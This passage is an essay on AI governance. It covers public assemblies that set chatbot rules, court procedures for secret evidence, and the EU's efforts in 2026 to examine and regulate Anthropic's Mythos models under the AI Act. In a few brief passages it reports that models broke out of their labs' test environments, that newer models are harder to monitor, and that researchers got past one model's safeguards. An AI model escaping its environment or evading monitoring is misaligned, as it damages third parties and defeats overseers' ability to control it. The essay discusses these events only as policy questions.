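Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran the best-documented experiment in 2023. They asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275.

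Software sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it, which prevented a large group from outvoting a small one. A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would score 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement supported by 99 per cent of one group and half of the other would score only about 0.5.

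The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's own. About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions tested and did about as well in mathematics and language. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its rules.

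The organisers reported making several choices that affected the result. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. They wrote 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's rules. They also removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. Their view of what was possible thus limited what the public could ask for. In a dispute about a frontier model, a developer might limit the public in the same way by saying that a safeguard is impossible when it is only expensive.

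The experiment produced a research model, and Anthropic did not repeat the process for its main product. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts.

Landemore, a political theorist who advises on citizens' assemblies, describes similar problems with OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which she advised. In 2023 the programme chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to try out ways of collecting public input. She thinks it achieved far less than OpenAI's reach would have allowed. OpenAI later compared its rules for model behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people from several countries, and in August 2025 it adopted some changes where the two differed.

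Meta's experiments involved more discussion. In 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality in small online groups. At two later forums, in 2023 and 2024, Meta asked more than 1,000 people each time about generative AI, including what chatbots should tell their users and how long companies should keep data. The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues reach a comparable number of people in dozens of countries but are closer to a repeated survey than to an assembly.

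Governments have been more willing to ask citizens about government use of AI. In 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State invited 40 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends on how the county should use it. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. In Ireland, a jury of 24 people made 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). An Irish parliamentary committee first called for a national citizens' assembly on AI in 2025, RTÉ reported, and did so again the following June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

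These experiments show that ordinary people can agree on rules for AI. They are much weaker evidence that an assembly could judge a release, because the participants never had to judge one or deal with evidence they weren't allowed to see.

### Learning and steering

Deliberation often improves knowledge. In 1994 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues gathered about 300 people in Manchester for a weekend to discuss crime policy, and participants answered more factual questions correctly afterwards. The Swiss organisers' final report includes no such test, but it does report that members viewed AI more favourably by the end, a statistically significant change.

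That could be learning or persuasion. A professor from the centre that organised the assembly gave the main introduction and spoke again at the expert hearings. One of the final proposals asks for lasting funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. Members may have supported this proposal on its merits, since 57 per cent of people in the earlier survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10 per cent trusted technology companies. They also rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who had been skilfully steered would probably give a high rating too. The assembly had no comparison group that heard from different experts.

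An experiment in Connecticut in 2002 suggests that unfamiliar subjects need the most care. Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues had participants discuss airport expansion, a well-known local dispute, and the sharing of tax revenue between towns, which few had thought about. Half discussed the subjects in the opposite order, so the researchers could measure the effect of each discussion. Discussion barely changed opinions on the airport but had a much larger effect on opinions about tax sharing. Safeguards on a frontier model are probably more like tax sharing, because few citizens have thought about them.

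Organisers could measure how much a briefing steers votes by giving different briefings to two randomly chosen halves of an assembly. With 20 people in each half, though, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 31 percentage points between their votes. With 500 in each half, that figure falls to about 6 points. An assembly of 40 could therefore detect only a large bias, and organisers would do better to test a briefing on a larger sample beforehand.

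### How courts handle secret evidence

Courts have long had to be fair to people who can't see all the evidence. The US Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980, partly to stop defendants from escaping trial by threatening to reveal secrets. Under the Act's procedure, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016), a judge first decides, in private if necessary, whether the secret is relevant and admissible. If it is, the government may offer a redacted version, a summary, or a statement admitting what the secret would tend to prove. For use at trial, the substitute must give the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

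If the judge rejects the substitute and the government still won't reveal the secret, the judge may exclude testimony, decide a disputed point against the government or dismiss the charges. The government can therefore lose its case through excessive secrecy, which gives it a reason to write a good summary. But the judge may not ask whether the information deserved to be secret, according to the ruling in *United States v. Rosen*.

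Defendants have objected to other parts of the procedure. Before trial, a judge may approve redactions after hearing only from the prosecution, so the defence can't explain why a missing detail matters. A court can also forbid lawyers with security clearance from telling their client what they have read. A defendant in the case over the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa argued that this denied him proper legal help, but the appeal court disagreed because his lawyers could still discuss the relevant facts with him.

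In some cases, British courts can go further and rely on evidence that one side never sees. A special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer, represents the excluded person's interests. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* describes how the advocate takes instructions before reading the secret material, then considers whether to ask for more documents or a summary, and tests the evidence before the judge. After reading the secret material, the advocate generally can't discuss it with the excluded person.

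In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set a minimum for what terrorism suspects must be told when they are placed under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts. According to UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others*, the suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. The details and sources can stay secret, but general assertions are not enough if the case rests mainly on closed evidence. A suspect who is told that he met a certain man in Leeds in May may be able to show that he was in hospital, but he cannot answer an allegation that says only that he "supports terrorism".

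The American test compares a summary with full disclosure, while the British test requires the summary to meet a minimum standard. The American test is stricter, but to apply it, a judge has to imagine what the defence would have done with the full evidence.

Special advocates are among the strongest critics of the British system. In April 2024, 25 of them, most of those in practice, refused new appointments, citing poor support and the government's failure to respond to a 2022 review that made 20 recommendations. One of the longest-serving advocates argued in *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024) that the system was unfair by design and that poor resources made it worse. In its reply that May, *The Government response to the independent report*, the UK government defended closed procedures as a proper balance between open justice and national security.

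The advocates' independence is also fragile. In January 2026 government lawyers' staff entered a special advocate's office and took papers from her safe, including legally privileged documents. Lawyers at MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had given the instruction to take them. According to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate*, the judge declined to find an improper purpose but had serious concerns about how officials retrieved the papers. He found no basis for the officials' suggestion that the advocate had acted improperly.

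Outside scrutiny can still overturn a claim of secrecy. In a case brought by Apple and several campaign groups, the British government argued that it would damage national security to confirm or deny that it had given Apple a technical capability notice, an order that can require a company to be able to provide access to users' data. The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) describes three hearings: one in public, one without the campaign groups, and one without the groups or Apple. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for whoever was absent. On 19 November the tribunal publicly confirmed that the notice existed, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026).

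### An advocate for the assembly

An assembly could have its own security-cleared advocate, with technical advisers. Members would first tell the advocate what they wanted to know and which answers would change their vote. They might ask whether a model's safeguards failed in many ways or only one. The advocate would read the evidence, question the examiners in a closed session and argue for more disclosure. An independent reviewer would check the answers for hazardous information before members saw them.

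British advocates usually have to take instructions before reading the evidence, but an assembly's members may think of their best questions after days of discussion. Members could safely keep sending questions because they have seen no secrets they could reveal, so only the replies would need checking.

The legal tests need some adjustment because citizens have no private knowledge of a model, whereas a suspect knows his own whereabouts. To give the advocate "effective instructions", citizens would need to know enough to say what evidence would change their recommendation. To apply the American test, the advocate could state publicly whether anything withheld would probably have changed the result.

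A penalty for secrecy like the American one would also be useful. If a developer withheld a decisive fact, the rules could require the assembly to assume the answer less favourable to the developer, or delay the release until the developer offered an adequate substitute. Opponents of a model could abuse this by demanding its most dangerous details and treating a refusal as proof of danger. So the reviewer should first decide whether the fact matters, as an American judge does.

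Like the examiners, the advocate should be independent of the developer and its government, and neither of them should control the room where the advocate keeps the papers. The reviewer's decisions should expire, since some information, such as details of a software flaw, stops being hazardous. British courts allowed closed procedures in 16 cases in the year to June 2025 and revoked permission in none, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026).

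### From advice to a binding vote

Even a well-informed recommendation may not affect the decision. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' comments on AI. Assemblies can be tied more or less closely to the decision.

| Link | What decision-makers must do | Example | Difficulty with restricted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | The Swiss assembly of 2025 | Officials need not say whether secret evidence led them to ignore it |
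| Duty to respond | Accept each recommendation or explain why not | The permanent citizens' council in German-speaking Belgium | "Secret reasons" can become an easy excuse |
| Power to call a referendum | Put the proposal to all voters | A permanent body proposed in Belgium, according to *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) | Most voters would know less than the assembly did |
| Binding vote | Carry out the result | A possible assembly on risk limits | Members may be bound by a summary that later proves misleading |

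A government's promise to citizens is a poor substitute for a legal duty. President Macron told the 150 members of France's climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". The government later weakened or dropped many of them, and members rated its handling of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

A duty to respond seems the best fit for a decision on a particular model, provided officials can't use secrecy to avoid it. If they reject a recommendation for secret reasons, the assembly's advocate could check whether those reasons exist and are serious enough, then report the finding to the members. Officials would remain responsible for the decision, and voters could still remove them.

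A binding vote makes more sense for deciding how much risk people will accept, because members need little restricted evidence to decide that. But 40 people are a small sample. If 45 per cent of the population would support a higher risk limit after the same deliberation, a random group of 40 would still have about a 21 per cent chance of producing a majority for it. Requiring two-thirds support, or using an assembly of 1,000 with a simple majority, would reduce that chance to less than 1 per cent. The two-thirds rule also makes it harder to pass a limit that most people want, so the designers would have to decide which limit applies if the vote fails.

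A national assembly also leaves out people in other countries who bear the same risk. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global assembly independent of developers and governments. They argue that the leading developers and countries would each prefer a shared slowdown to a risky lead, but only if they trust the others to slow down too. Evaluators hired by the companies can't assure a rival government of that, so Landemore and Tang want a witness that all sides find credible. Random selection might help make an assembly credible, but its members would still depend on someone else's inspections.

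Landemore suggests starting with a faster consultation through chatbots that already reach about a billion people each. AI would summarise the answers into interim principles with no legal force, which online discussions and later assemblies could replace. Landemore concedes that the consultation would be unrepresentative and that AI models tend to compress the diversity of human values. The chatbot companies would also collect and summarise the public's views on how to restrict their own products. Independent researchers would need access to the original answers, with names removed, to check that the summary had not left out demands the companies disliked.

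## Judging whether a decision right is real or nominal

Governments that vote on a model depend on a briefing, much as citizens do. Critics of shared decisions argue that a vote without technical insight is a vote in name only. The European Union in 2026 is a good case for judging that argument. It had a large market, an AI law and an AI Office with more than 100 staff, but for months it couldn't test a model that worried its cybersecurity officials.

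### What a holder without insight can't do

Suppose a developer asks the holder of a decision right whether to release a model with filter A or filter B. A holder with its own engineers could reply that the model shouldn't have internet access at all. Without them, the holder will probably pick a filter, because it can't easily frame a different question or notice what the briefing leaves out, and it can't tell whether an alternative it proposed would work. It still casts the vote, but the people who wrote the briefing have already chosen the question, the evidence and the options.

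Some of this has little to do with expertise. Suppose the developer runs 20 tests and the model fails four. If the developer chooses five results for the briefing, it can choose five passes. If the holder draws five at random from the full list, it has a 72 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Anyone can draw numbers from a list, so a rule about who chooses would solve much of the problem. But a random draw can't reveal a test that nobody ran. In the Larch example, it took an expert to point out that a two-hour limit was too short.

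Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which drew on federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods in the United States, ranks participation on eight rungs by how much power people have over a decision. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use meetings to win people over or treat their complaints as a personal failing. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people can listen, speak and perhaps get a few seats on a board, but can't make anyone act on what they say. Real power begins at partnership and increases through delegated power to citizen control. NATO's nuclear consultation would rank fairly low on this scale, despite the detailed briefings, because the US president kept the right to decide.

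Arnstein also thought partnership worked best when residents could hire and fire their own technicians and lawyers. By that standard, a holder of a decision right needs independent advice, which costs far less than a frontier model.

A nominal role in a decision can be worse than none. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look fair while giving them little control over it. After a disaster, a government that had no vote on the release can at least say so. If a government voted for the release on the basis of a misleading briefing, the developer can point to its consent, much as the White House did after briefing Congress on wiretapping.

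### Does testing require building?

Some politicians conclude that Europe can't oversee frontier AI unless it builds its own. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament called for home-grown frontier technology after Anthropic kept its new model from European authorities. One of them, Sandro Gozi, said Europe couldn't depend on private companies or on decisions taken elsewhere to understand its weaknesses.

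One practical argument for this view is that people who train large models learn where the models tend to go wrong. Another is that testers need many of the same chips that builders do. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* adds that Europe's shortage of computing power, investment capital and frontier developers leaves it with fewer people who can do this kind of work. But a test team can hire people who used to build models, and it can practise on models with public weights. The argument from bargaining power is harder to answer, because a state with its own frontier developer can fall back on that developer if a foreign supplier cuts it off.

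Critics also object that developers decide what counts as safe. Quartz reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked the US Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. The company was asking for more outside control, but it also proposed which risks the rules should cover: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The rules would apply to large companies with models trained using more than 10^25 operations.

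Governments can write such definitions themselves. EU lawmakers had put the same figure of 10^25 operations into the AI Act two years earlier, and the EU's Code of Practice includes harmful manipulation of people among its main risks, although Anthropic's four categories leave it out. Still, each developer that signs the Code proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office, which can object.

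### Europe without Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software. According to The Decoder, Politico spoke with officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test the model.

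Within days of Anthropic's announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute had published its own assessment of Mythos. It found a significant leap in ability but couldn't say for certain whether the model could break into well-defended systems. The institute had no legal powers, but it had £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff (some recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and experience testing at least 16 models.

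Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, with as little risk of leaks and as little bureaucracy as possible. Law called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" by comparison. If that was Anthropic's reason, it was applying the usual argument against giving more outsiders access, and a good record was enough for a government to get access.

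The EU also had a legal problem. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Mythos was not on the market. If it had been, Anthropic would have had binding duties. The Decoder notes that under EU guidelines even internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. EU law doesn't usually leave the critical decision about medicines, aircraft or chemicals to the company. Tech Policy Press points out that the AI Act requires an assessment before sale for some high-risk uses of AI, but not for the most capable general-purpose models.

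On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that she also said the Office's analysis showed significant capabilities. Without access, the Office must have based that analysis largely on what Anthropic and other testers had published.

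It is less clear how much harm the exclusion did. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, worried that European banks, which run ageing software, could not test it against Mythos as big American banks could. Hans de Vries, a former board member of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told the same hearing that companies were already repairing flaws successfully with less sophisticated models.

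### Talks, and an offer from a competitor

By 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. That week OpenAI offered its own cybersecurity model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, and briefings from its engineers to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said that companies like his shouldn't be the only judges of cyber safety. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look more helpful than Anthropic.

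The Commission was still seeking access to the model on 28 May, when Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco that day to ask for it. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had said that the EU would, if needed, make sure it got access once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

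By then the Commission had to persuade the US government as well as Anthropic. Schaefer reported in May that the government opposed, on security grounds, giving the model to more users.

### The directive of 12 June

Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successors to Mythos Preview, a directive blocked foreign nationals from accessing them, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* explains that the order used export controls and applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so in practice Americans lost access too.

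The reason for the order is still disputed. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* attributes it to researchers showing how to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Froman lists that explanation with two others: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without asking the White House, and that the administration was continuing an older quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

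On 30 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of approved American agencies and Glasswing participants. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with stronger filters. That day the Commission confirmed that ENISA did not yet have access to Mythos, though Anthropic had offered it, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA may have gained access since, but neither the Commission nor Anthropic appears to have said so.

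The order led European politicians who agree on little else to call for Europe to depend less on American AI. They included Gabriel Attal of the French centre, Jordan Bardella of the French far right and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says foreign users must choose between models they could lose at any time and domestic or open ones, mostly Chinese, that are slightly less advanced.

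### Washington's part in choosing users

The government kept its influence after the models came back. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the lists of partners that get early access to their cybersecurity models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* connects the change to Gold Eagle, a new White House clearing house for software flaws that AI finds. One of CNBC's two sources said the programme would put the White House in charge of which companies could use new models.

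A White House official denied this, saying the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts could be partly true, since companies that had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models might follow a voluntary request closely.

IAPP reports that members of the European Parliament asked Anthropic's representative, Greenberg, about American influence over the company's releases abroad. Greenberg replied that Anthropic would keep working with the US government towards a framework that customers and governments could rely on. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, said the hearing showed that Anthropic didn't care about Europe, but even a company that did care might not have been free to agree to European requests.

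### The powers that began in August

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through the AI Office. Three articles matter most.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documents and any further information it needs to check that the developer is complying. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself if that information is not enough, or to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole. After consulting a board of national representatives, the Office can require access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can use its own staff or appoint outside experts. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk, and lets it restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission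 can order a developer to reduce a serious EU-wide risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concerns.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's powers apply wherever a company is based. A company can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

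A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales. A developer that would lose more than that by delaying a model might prefer to pay the fine. But if it earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost nearly seven times as much as the fine. The power to close the EU market to a developer is therefore probably the more effective threat, at least against a company that sells a lot in Europe.

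The EU's powers under the AI Act are weaker against a model that nobody sells in the EU, such as Mythos Preview. The Act also doesn't bind the US government. If the EU orders a company to open a model to European examiners while a US export order forbids it, the company has to break one of the two orders, and its staff and servers are mostly in the United States.

### The AI Office at work

Two articles give counts of the staff available to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Agence Europe) cites a parliamentary reply in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity.

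Forty people could do a fair amount of testing. If five developers each release four major models a year, and each model takes five people 20 working days to test and another 20 for preparation and reporting, the work comes to 4,000 working days a year, a little under half of what 40 people can do. The same people also have to read developers' reports and investigate incidents, but the task isn't hopeless just because there are only 40 of them.

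Skilled staff may be harder to find. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 at the Office, while technical staff at leading developers can easily earn more than $1 million. The Office also had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser at the time. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it has since appointed the adviser. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, who could tell it about tests that a developer left out of its reports.

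The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of the most capable models got additional questions. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, including whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

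That question followed the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. Euronews, which broke the story, reports in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient before sending formal requests. The Office did not need to own a frontier model to see that it had not received enough.

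The law may not cover the incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Constantin's outlet or its sources that this exemption covers the developers' own tests.

If they are right, the EU can regulate a model sold in the EU but not one that escapes from a laboratory and damages a European company.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A regulator that has to ask how many incidents occurred depends on the developer's count, which may be incomplete, as when Anthropic's own first scan missed one of four incidents.

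Uuk also describes an open letter from three European organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. They also urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

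### Hungary's plan for teams inside the laboratories

In October Hungary published an informal discussion paper that goes further. It proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team of experts from the EU, who would join developers' work while they were building and testing a model. According to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, the experts would assess risks and could slow or stop development of a model they judged dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, presented the idea again in Brussels on 1 December. He said Europe had to move beyond studies and ministerial declarations, and that companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

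Tanács noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for independent outside experts in development and testing. The six METR evaluators in Anthropic's offices already do something similar, but they can only report what they find. The Hungarian team would have similar insight and the power to act on it, and would see a model before the decision to release it.

A team of experts working inside the laboratories would also be much harder to set up. The most important laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials have no right of entry, so the team would need the consent of the companies and probably of Washington. The EU could make that consent a condition of selling in Europe, but a developer might then sell there later or not at all. Experts who work inside a laboratory for months would also learn its training methods. For now, the plan is a proposal from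 one EU government to the other 26.

### What the EU has now

By early December 2026 the EU had the legal right to obtain information about a model, evaluate it and restrict it in the EU market. It had used its right to information. OpenAI had offered the AI Office a cybersecurity model, and the office could use models on general sale like any other customer. The office had not announced an evaluation of its own under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine under these rules.

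Its influence outside that market was mostly diplomatic. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support the industry's own efforts "to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). On those terms the companies would set the pace with the EU's help. Uuk reports that the Commission is also pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections will make one more likely.

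### Can outsiders judge what they can't build?

Defenders of shared decisions point out that people without technical training routinely rule on technical evidence. A judge who can't read a DNA profile can decide a case that depends on one, because each side can bring an expert and question the other side's. American judges are also supposed to ask about a method's known error rate, which is much like asking for a catch rate.

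A legislature can get an independent opinion on secret weapons research without developing the weapons itself. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that worked for the US Congress, published a study of President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. The physicist Ashton Carter wrote it after reading secret studies done for the government, and concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide policy. The Pentagon wanted the study withdrawn, but the agency had outside experts review it and stood by it. Congress abolished the agency eleven years later, which shows that the holder of a decision right can also choose to give up its own experts.

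These examples depend on someone who has both access to the evidence and a reason to challenge it. Carter had the secret studies, and lawyers in a civil case can usually force the other side to hand over documents. The AI Office had neither secret test records nor a rival expert when it discussed Mythos in May.

Drug approval is a better model for release decisions. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration, thought the safety evidence was too thin. The law allowed the drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected, so she kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She also read in a British journal that the drug might damage nerves, and asked the company to address this. In late 1961 doctors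 linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. Kelsey could judge the evidence without making the drug, and the law let her keep it off the market while she waited for answers.

Market power can also compel disclosure. In March 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their products work with Windows. It appointed Neil Barrett, a British computer expert from a list Microsoft had drawn up, to judge what Microsoft supplied. Barrett found the documents inadequate. Microsoft complied in October 2007, after a further fine of €280.5 million and a defeat in court. The Commission won with a hired expert and no operating system of its own, but it took three and a half years, long enough for a frontier developer to have replaced its models several times.

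The EU is still willing to use its market as leverage. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU had fined large technology companies billions of euros within a week. But a company can respond by staying out of that market or delaying its entry. Meta launched Threads in the EU five months later than in the United States because of uncertainty about European rules. If a developer similarly delayed the European release of a model that strengthens cyber defences, Europe would be safer from misuse by its own residents but no safer from attackers elsewhere.

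The events of 2026 best support the reply that holders can employ their own experts. The British government got to test Mythos without building it, while the EU, with a much larger market, got only meetings. The comparison is imperfect because Britain also has close security ties with the United States and can recruit from Google DeepMind in London. But another government could build up a staff and record like the institute's in a few years, at a small fraction of the cost of a frontier developer.

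The argument from market power has partial support. Market power made companies answer questions after August, but it couldn't obtain a model that was not on the market and Washington wanted to restrict. The comparison with courts has the least support so far. The AI Office acted a little like a judge when it rejected the companies' voluntary documents as insufficient, but nobody with equal access argued the other side.

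The critique also treats insight and power as more closely connected than they are. The US government took Fable 5 away from foreign users for 19 days, and observers still can't agree on why. Its power came from jurisdiction over the company, and would have been just as great if its officials had misunderstood the model. A holder with power but no insight can therefore change the outcome, and may make it worse. The British institute understood Mythos well enough to publish an assessment, but it couldn't have stopped Anthropic from using or sharing the model. A holder in that position can only try to persuade those who have power.

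### Six tests of a decision right

A reader who wants to know whether a right is real can ask six things about it.

A decision right is more likely to be real if its holder can demand new tests rather than only read the results of old ones, choose the examiner, and get answers in time to affect the decision. It is also more likely to be real if the holder can refuse an action, the action stops when it does, and it can enforce the refusal against a developer that goes ahead anyway. A past decision that the holder changed is further evidence that the right is real.

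Each question about a decision right is worth answering twice, once from the legal text and once from the record of how the right has been used. A power that nobody has used may be a strong deterrent or may fail the first time someone tries to use it, and a reader can't tell which from the legal text.

| Test | What EU law provides | The record by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand a new test | The AI Office can evaluate a model itself | Two rounds of questions, and no announced evaluation | Yes on paper |
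| Choose the examiner | It can use its own staff or appoint experts | Developers still choose most outside evaluators | Yes on paper |
| Get an answer in time | It can set deadlines, but a release need not wait for the answer | It was still asking about the summer's incidents in November | Mostly no |
| Refuse | It can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, but has no vote on training | No refusal | Partly |
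| Enforce the refusal | It can fine the developer and close the EU market | No fine under these rules | Probably in Europe, not elsewhere |
| Point to a changed decision | Not a matter of law | OpenAI's offer of access is the nearest candidate | Not yet |

The EU's right is therefore more than nominal, since the Commission could remove a model from a market of about 450 million people. But the right is largely untested, and it covers sales much better than training or internal use. Smaller states would do worse by almost every measure. Barbados could insist on its kill switch, but a developer could give up the Barbadian market and lose almost no revenue.

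A right also has to pass these tests together. Its holder gains little from demanding a model evaluation if the result arrives after the release, or from refusing a release if it can't enforce the refusal. If a right passes each of the first five tests 80 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, it passes all five only 33 per cent of the time. A government negotiating for a right should therefore strengthen its weakest part rather than its strongest. For the EU, the weakest part is probably timing. A rule that a release must wait until the developer has answered the AI Office's questions would help more than a larger fine, and would give the Office something like Kelsey's power to restart the clock.

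The sixth test is the hardest to apply fairly. If a holder never changes a decision, the developer may be ignoring the holder, or it may have dropped its riskiest plans because it expected the holder to refuse them. OpenAI's offer in May is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI made it before the AI Office had any enforcement powers, but when a deadline was approaching and it had a chance to embarrass a rival.

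Holders could reduce this uncertainty by having the developer give an examiner its release plan, including the date, safeguards and intended users, before it hears their views. The examiner could keep the plan sealed and later compare it with what the developer does. Differences wouldn't prove that the holders caused them, but if the developer kept to its sealed plans over several releases, despite every objection, the holders would have good reason to think their right was nominal.
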